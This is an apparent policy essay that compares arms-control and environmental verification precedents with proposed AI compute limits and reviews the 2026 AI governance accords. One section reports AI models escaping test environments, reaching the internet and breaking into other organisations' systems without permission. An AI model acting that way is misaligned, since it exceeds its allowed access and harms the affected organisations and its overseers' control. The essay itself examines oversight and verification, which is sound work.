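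Iran's case began more successfully. In 2015 it agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years and to keep only a small stock of enriched uranium. For the first ten years, the limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but this did not keep the United States in the deal once a new president opposed it. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits openly in 2019, was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol that year.

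In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA's last estimate of the near-weapons-grade stock, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 per cent enrichment, that comes to:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

The agency no longer knows where this material is. Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, that Iran had not let inspectors into the sites since they were bombed. Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first, and the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment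 plant, its report says* (2026).

European governments had UN sanctions on Iran restored in September 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. Nuclear facilities were again among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A memorandum that June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). In November, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed an Al Arabiya report that mediators were proposing an enrichment limit of 3.67 per cent, the same as in 2015. This is weak evidence that a deal was near, because Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the report relied on unnamed sources.

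The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. A government that bombed a forbidden data centre would face a similar problem if the owner had moved some of the chips out beforehand. MIRI's draft treats such attacks as a last resort, and Iran's case suggests they could leave the attackers knowing less than before.

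### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. It bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, but sets no numerical limits. The same germ can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory, so the threshold depends largely on intent. The convention set up no inspectorate. A state that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

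The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it ran an enormous weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian drug and vaccine work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it from outside the country. In 1992 a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson began investigating in the city, and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

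By then an insider had revealed far more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. It had employed tens of thousands of people. If each had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, somebody almost certainly would have done so within months, but no senior scientist did until 14 years after the ban began. An AI agreement therefore shouldn't rely on whistleblowers in a closed state, at least if the state can choose the staff and keep them from travelling.

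Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Other members negotiated a system of inspections until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which compares nuclear, chemical and biological agreements with export controls, concludes that verification is essential. The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a great power's signature isn't enough, but weaker evidence that inspections would have worked, because a vaccine factory can be switched to making weapons and cleaned before inspectors arrive.

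### A gas that scientists could measure from abroad

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set dates for ending the production of gases that damage the ozone layer. For CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, the worldwide deadline was 2010. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring concentrations of the gases in the air.

In 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka announced that CFC-11 emissions in 2014 to 2016 had been about 25 per cent above the average for 2002 to 2012, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but those emissions should have been falling. To find the source, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, combined frequent measurements from one station in South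 Korea and one in Japan with models of how air moves. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take 3,000. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers couldn't locate all of the rest because too few stations were near other possible sources.

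Journalists and campaigners had meanwhile reported that Chinese foam makers were using the banned gas, and the authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* reports that China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. Global emissions of the gas fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level.

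CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, calls this the first known substantive violation of the protocol, and Montzka thinks the protocol passed the test. Publicity may not be the only reason emissions fell. Emissions of related chemicals began to fall a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. The violators seem to have been companies, which China's government had little reason to protect. A government would have much more reason to protect its own secret AI project.

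### Limits on battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty provided no inspectors. The parties told one another the size of each new ship, and otherwise relied on diplomats and spies. A battleship under construction is hard to hide, but a foreign observer can't easily tell how much it weighs.

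For nearly 15 years the limits largely prevented a race in battleships. But the treaty allowed an unlimited number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and the navies soon began building cruisers of exactly that size. Britain, Japan and the United States did not agree on totals for cruisers until 1930. Some navies also understated their ships' weight. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the limit.

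By then the system was ending because Japan no longer accepted a smaller navy than the British and American ones. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and worked hard to conceal its size. The treaty therefore ended mostly because a country that resented its lower status legally withdrew. An AI agreement with privileged members would face the same danger.

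The cruisers are the closest precedent for what developers might do under a compute threshold. Naval designers fitted as much fighting power as they could into 10,000 tons. AI developers would similarly try to get as much capability as possible out of 10²⁴ FLOP and spend more on what the limit didn't cover, such as letting models reason for longer. Negotiators took eight years to limit the number of cruisers, which would be far too slow for AI.

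### How AI compares

| Limited item | How visible it is | Civilian use | How fast a violator gains | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Large plants are visible, small ones can be hidden | Power and medicine | Weeks to years | Other energy sources, and allies' protection instead of a bomb |
| Biological agents | Very hard to see from outside | Medicine and research | Possibly weeks once a factory exists | Other weapons |
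| CFC-11 | Plants can be hidden, but the gas can't | Foam and cooling | Profit at once, with slow damage to the ozone layer | Other chemicals do the same job |
| Battleships | Hard to hide, but hard to weigh | None | Several years per ship | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft |
| Large AI training runs | Large clusters are visible, small ones are not | Very wide | Possibly months | Existing models for some work, better algorithms for getting round the limit |

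A forbidden AI training run is harder to detect than a nuclear plant but easier to detect than banned work in a biological laboratory, and how easy depends on the size of the run. The gas banned under the Montreal Protocol drifted to measuring stations in other countries, an advantage that AI monitoring lacks. A training run gives off heat and draws power, but so does a permitted data centre, so these signs alone don't identify a forbidden run.

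AI compares worst with most of these cases on civilian use. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, and a foam maker can switch chemicals. A fixed ceiling on AI might forbid the model that a hospital or factory most wants to buy. The conditional design does better because it wouldn't rule out such a model.

Slow detection is almost as worrying. Illegal CFC-11 emissions rose for about five years before scientists reported them, and the Soviet germ programme lasted much longer. If an AI project's breakout time is measured in months, either delay would be too long to stop it in time. Even a gigawatt-scale data centre may take only twelve months to build, on the fastest plan that Finke cites. The IAEA visits more often when a state could use its nuclear material in a weapon sooner. The same practice would work well for AI, but the interval between visits would have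 to keep shrinking as algorithms improved.

Substitutes can help an agreement or undermine it. Replacement chemicals made the Montreal Protocol easier to obey, while navies could keep competing by building cruisers without breaking the Washington Naval Treaty. In AI, existing and specialised models could do much of the useful work, making a limit easier to obey, but better algorithms and copying from stronger models could produce what the limit was meant to prevent.

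### How much hope to take from the record

Baker, writing in 2023, is cautiously optimistic. The strongest monitoring systems for nuclear non-proliferation, American and Russian missiles, and nuclear tests had no known major failures by then. No state had acquired nuclear weapons while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sensors detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced. The only accusation of serious secret cheating under the three most heavily inspected missile treaties was made against Russia, 26 years after the treaty concerned took effect.

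Governments also came to accept inspections they had once refused. The Soviet Union rejected them in its first missile agreements with the United States, in 1972, because it feared spying. It accepted them for intermediate-range missiles in 1987 and for long-range ones a few years later. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) similarly argues that states begin with narrow, practical measures and build on them, as they did in aviation and nuclear safety.

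Fear of losing trade secrets may be manageable too. According to an IAEA report quoted by Baker, there has been no substantiated case of the agency leaking safeguards information since 1970. The agency has an interest in saying so, but governments that had lost secrets would have had reason to complain. Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear verification or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on nuclear verification in 2022. His optimism depends on engineers first developing secure ways to check what chips are doing, and it predates the loss of access in Iran.

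Sceptics focus more on what happened after violations were detected. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the common objections, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the large role of private actors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that no outside power can force a state to keep an arms-control agreement. States mostly rely on the threat of responding in kind, which becomes harder as more states acquire the technology.

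Governments strengthened nuclear inspections because Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and expanded air monitoring because someone had released thousands of tonnes of CFC-11. Both failures were survivable, and governments had years to correct them. If the first serious violation of an AI agreement could produce an uncontrollable system, the parties would need to find gaps in the monitoring beforehand, through trials in which they try to cheat one another.

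The nuclear record is most relevant to an agreement that covers only very large clusters, which need industrial sites and chips from a few factories. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would make the agreement more like the biological weapons ban, which has the worst record of the four. In biology, the equipment is ordinary and the forbidden work looks much like the permitted kind.

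## Whether the United States, China and the leading companies would accept it

In the autumn of 2026, governments and AI companies signed three documents about controlling frontier AI, and the American and Chinese presidents met twice. Neither the documents nor the meetings produced a shared threshold. Still, the signed documents are better evidence than speeches of what the signatories would accept, and their omissions are also informative.

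### The break-ins behind the documents

Leaders were reacting to a summer in which AI models repeatedly escaped their test environments. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to a statement by the head of the Future of Life Institute, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

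These incidents are good evidence that developers can't reliably contain their models during tests, but much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is close. MIRI had suggested that a near miss might change governments' minds. Governments did respond to the incidents within weeks, but only with non-binding documents.

### The Call for Control

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" came out the same day as the panel's warning. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had recruited other leaders partly by text message, and Canada's Mark Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal article by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026).

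The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. This last request comes closest to the schemes researchers have proposed, but the signatories ask UN members only to "explore" such an institution, and they don't say which capabilities would trigger a meeting or what the states would do there.

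At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. A day later the count was 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

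Those who did sign control little of the world's frontier AI, but they have some leverage. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch, and few large developers would want to lose the European market. Aguirre urges every country to shut out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements, though the Call contains no promise to do so. Governments could do this without American or Chinese approval, but they would risk a trade dispute with both countries.

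The UN would be a difficult route to an agreement. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council on 23 September and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. But the United States and China can each veto anything the Council might impose, and Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Assembly could set up an advisory or technical body over the two countries' objections, but it couldn't make either of them admit inspectors.

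### The White House accord

Eight days after the Call, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control. Staff monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and after release. A second internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks this independently. A board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

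Covering training is useful because the summer's incidents happened during tests rather than after release. But the reports go to the company's own board, and a rival that never sees them gets no assurance that the company is being careful.

The accord's one rule about behaviour is that companies should ensure their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Models from three of the six signatories had already gone beyond their test environments. If it happened again, the company would have broken its commitment, but Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

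On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, internal staff can raise valid warnings without changing the company's decisions. The auditor and the board committee might catch such a failure if someone tells them about the warnings.

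### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration that day, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, as the Japanese developer Sakana AI was no longer included. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

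The signatories committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and build a shared public repository. They also want rapid alerts about serious incidents, and the governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All of this would help prepare for a capability threshold, because testers in different countries can't apply one until they get comparable results.

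Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down any model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This goes further than most voluntary commitments, but they named no circumstances in which they would have to shut a model down. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

The published versions differ on verification. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas where the participants want urgent results, but the Canadian version omits it from the same sentence. Somebody evidently added or removed the word late in the process, which suggests that at least one participant cared about it, although the sentence creates no duty in either version.

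### What each document contains

| Document | Threshold | Monitoring | Consequence | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Mentions capability thresholds but sets none | Asks for independent evaluation and an institution to enable verification | States would convene | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | None, apart from a rule that models shouldn't hack systems | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company should fix the problem | None |
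| Paris declaration, 9 November | None | Independent evaluation, shared results and incident reports | None specified, though governments recognise a need to clarify liability | None |

The documents have no exit clauses because a signatory can stop complying whenever it likes. Exit clauses would matter more if the documents limited anything, since states and companies would then want to know how long the limits would last.

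The lists of signatories, as of 22 September for the Call and 10 November for the Paris declaration, overlap less than one might expect:

| Party | Call for Control | White House accord | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | Not a party | No |
| Britain, France, Japan | No | Not parties | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Not a party | No |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | For leaders only | Yes | Yes |
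| Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | For leaders only | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Mistral AI | For leaders only | No | Yes |
| Chinese developers | For leaders only | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents open to companies. No Chinese developer signed either, although three had signed the voluntary Seoul commitments in 2024. So even the weakest promises of 2026 don't cover all the competing companies, and a company that kept them could still point to a rival that had made none.

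### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. At the end of the three-day summit, the two governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is the most reliable evidence available because both governments announced it. An earlier account of the summit, Mills (2026), *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes the American trade representative as saying there were "no specific new AI developments" and Trump as wanting to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

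The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The public record of the talks is mostly what each side said about them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same meeting that regulation could hamper innovation.

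The most specific claim came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

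Without a text, it is hard to say what the limit is. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. A government could also comply with either rule by having an officer approve each of the computer's recommendations after a few seconds' thought, and another country would be unlikely to find out. Presidents Biden and Xi set a better precedent in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment but one that the White House put in writing.

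As far as either government has announced, neither meeting covered the amount of computing, the capabilities of models or access to data centres. The incident channel might still be a useful first component, because to use it the two governments have to agree on what counts as an incident, which would give them a little practice in setting a threshold together.

### What China says it wants

China's official position sounds closer to the Call than America's does. In its account of the Shenzhen talks, quoted by Thorbecke, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi had used similar words at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs. China's foreign ministry had already called for AI to remain under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023,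 which also supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. The initiative opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt other countries' supply of AI technology, which in practice means American chip controls.

China's decision not to sign the Call is therefore a little surprising. The Call says that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and asks UN members to explore an institution. China has little reason to object to those words. It may dislike the part about verification, or the fact that mostly Western leaders organised the text, or it may see no reason to accept limits while the United States accepts none. If China objects to verification, a monitored threshold has little chance, but if it objects only to being bound when the United States is not, it might join a scheme that bound both.

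"Human control" is also easy to endorse. Any developer can say that its model is under control until something goes wrong, so the principle doesn't rule out any particular training run. The statements show that China's leaders want to be seen as favouring safety, but are weak evidence of whether they would accept inspectors.

Chips remain the obvious obstacle. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including on those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may still buy because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. If they catch up sooner than he expects, the United States will have less to offer in exchange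 for a limit, and inspectors will have more factories to watch.

### First steps or a replacement

These documents can be read as the beginning of a monitored threshold, since several parts of them would be useful for one later. The White House accord accepts outside auditors in principle, the Paris declaration should make test results easier to compare, and the American and Chinese governments will have a place to report incidents. The accord also allows for its measures to become law eventually, and Amodei, who wants much more than it provides, called it only "a start". Support has grown. Britain, France and Japan stayed out of the Call but signed in Paris seven weeks later. Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to share methods for testing advanced AI.

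The other reading is that governments and companies are signing these documents to avoid accepting a threshold. A president under pressure after a string of break-ins can say that the industry has dealt with them. David Sacks, who had argued all along for leaving restraint to the companies, said after the signing that they were "accepting responsibility". Basu says the accord formalises self-regulation as Washington's response. As Britain, France and Japan joined, the documents contained less. The Paris text omits the Call's institution and capability thresholds, and its signatories agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident reports would help. The British-Norwegian statement expressly creates no rights or obligations.

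The second reading fits the White House better at present. Trump has rejected international governance at the UN and domestic regulation at home, and Støre complained to the Journal that he hears the president say that only beating China matters. The first reading is more plausible for Norway, Finland and Canada, since their leaders asked for verification before anyone offered it and Carney has proposed a global body for "technology stability". But those countries don't control the frontier developers. The leading companies fall between the two readings, since they have accepted auditors and shutdown mechanisms, which impose some burden on them, but no limit that would stop them from training the next model.

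Officials may sign the accord to avoid a law, but the auditors it brings in may then produce evidence that supports passing one.

### Events that would settle it

The first test should come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. If both governments publish the same sentence on military AI, the Shenzhen understanding will have survived legal review. If they publish nothing, Bessent's account will look more like one side's hopes.

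The incident channel will be more useful if governments use it to report their own embarrassing incidents. If a Chinese model broke into a foreign hospital's computers and Beijing told Washington before Washington found out, that would be stronger evidence of willingness to be monitored than another statement about human control. If the two governments used the channel only to complain about each other, that would be evidence for the second reading.

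The first bad audit should help show whether the White House accord is leading to binding rules or replacing them. If a company delays a model because its outside auditor objects, and says so publicly, Congress would have a practice it could write into law. If an auditor finds serious problems and the public learns of them only through a leak, or if the administration cites the accord as a reason to oppose binding rules, the accord is replacing them. The Paris declaration is simpler to judge, by whether the repository exists in a year and whether Google and Meta have put anything in it.

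Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when the country holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain plans to bring international AI standards to the G20. A draft that set a threshold and specified who would check it would go well beyond anything signed in 2026, even if the threshold were far too high. If the text did neither, American and Chinese signatures on it would add little.

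A joint trial of verification equipment, of the kind the November study by Chinese and Western researchers could support, would be even more convincing, because it would cost money and put some secrets at risk. A government that only wanted to look responsible could do so with less expense and risk.
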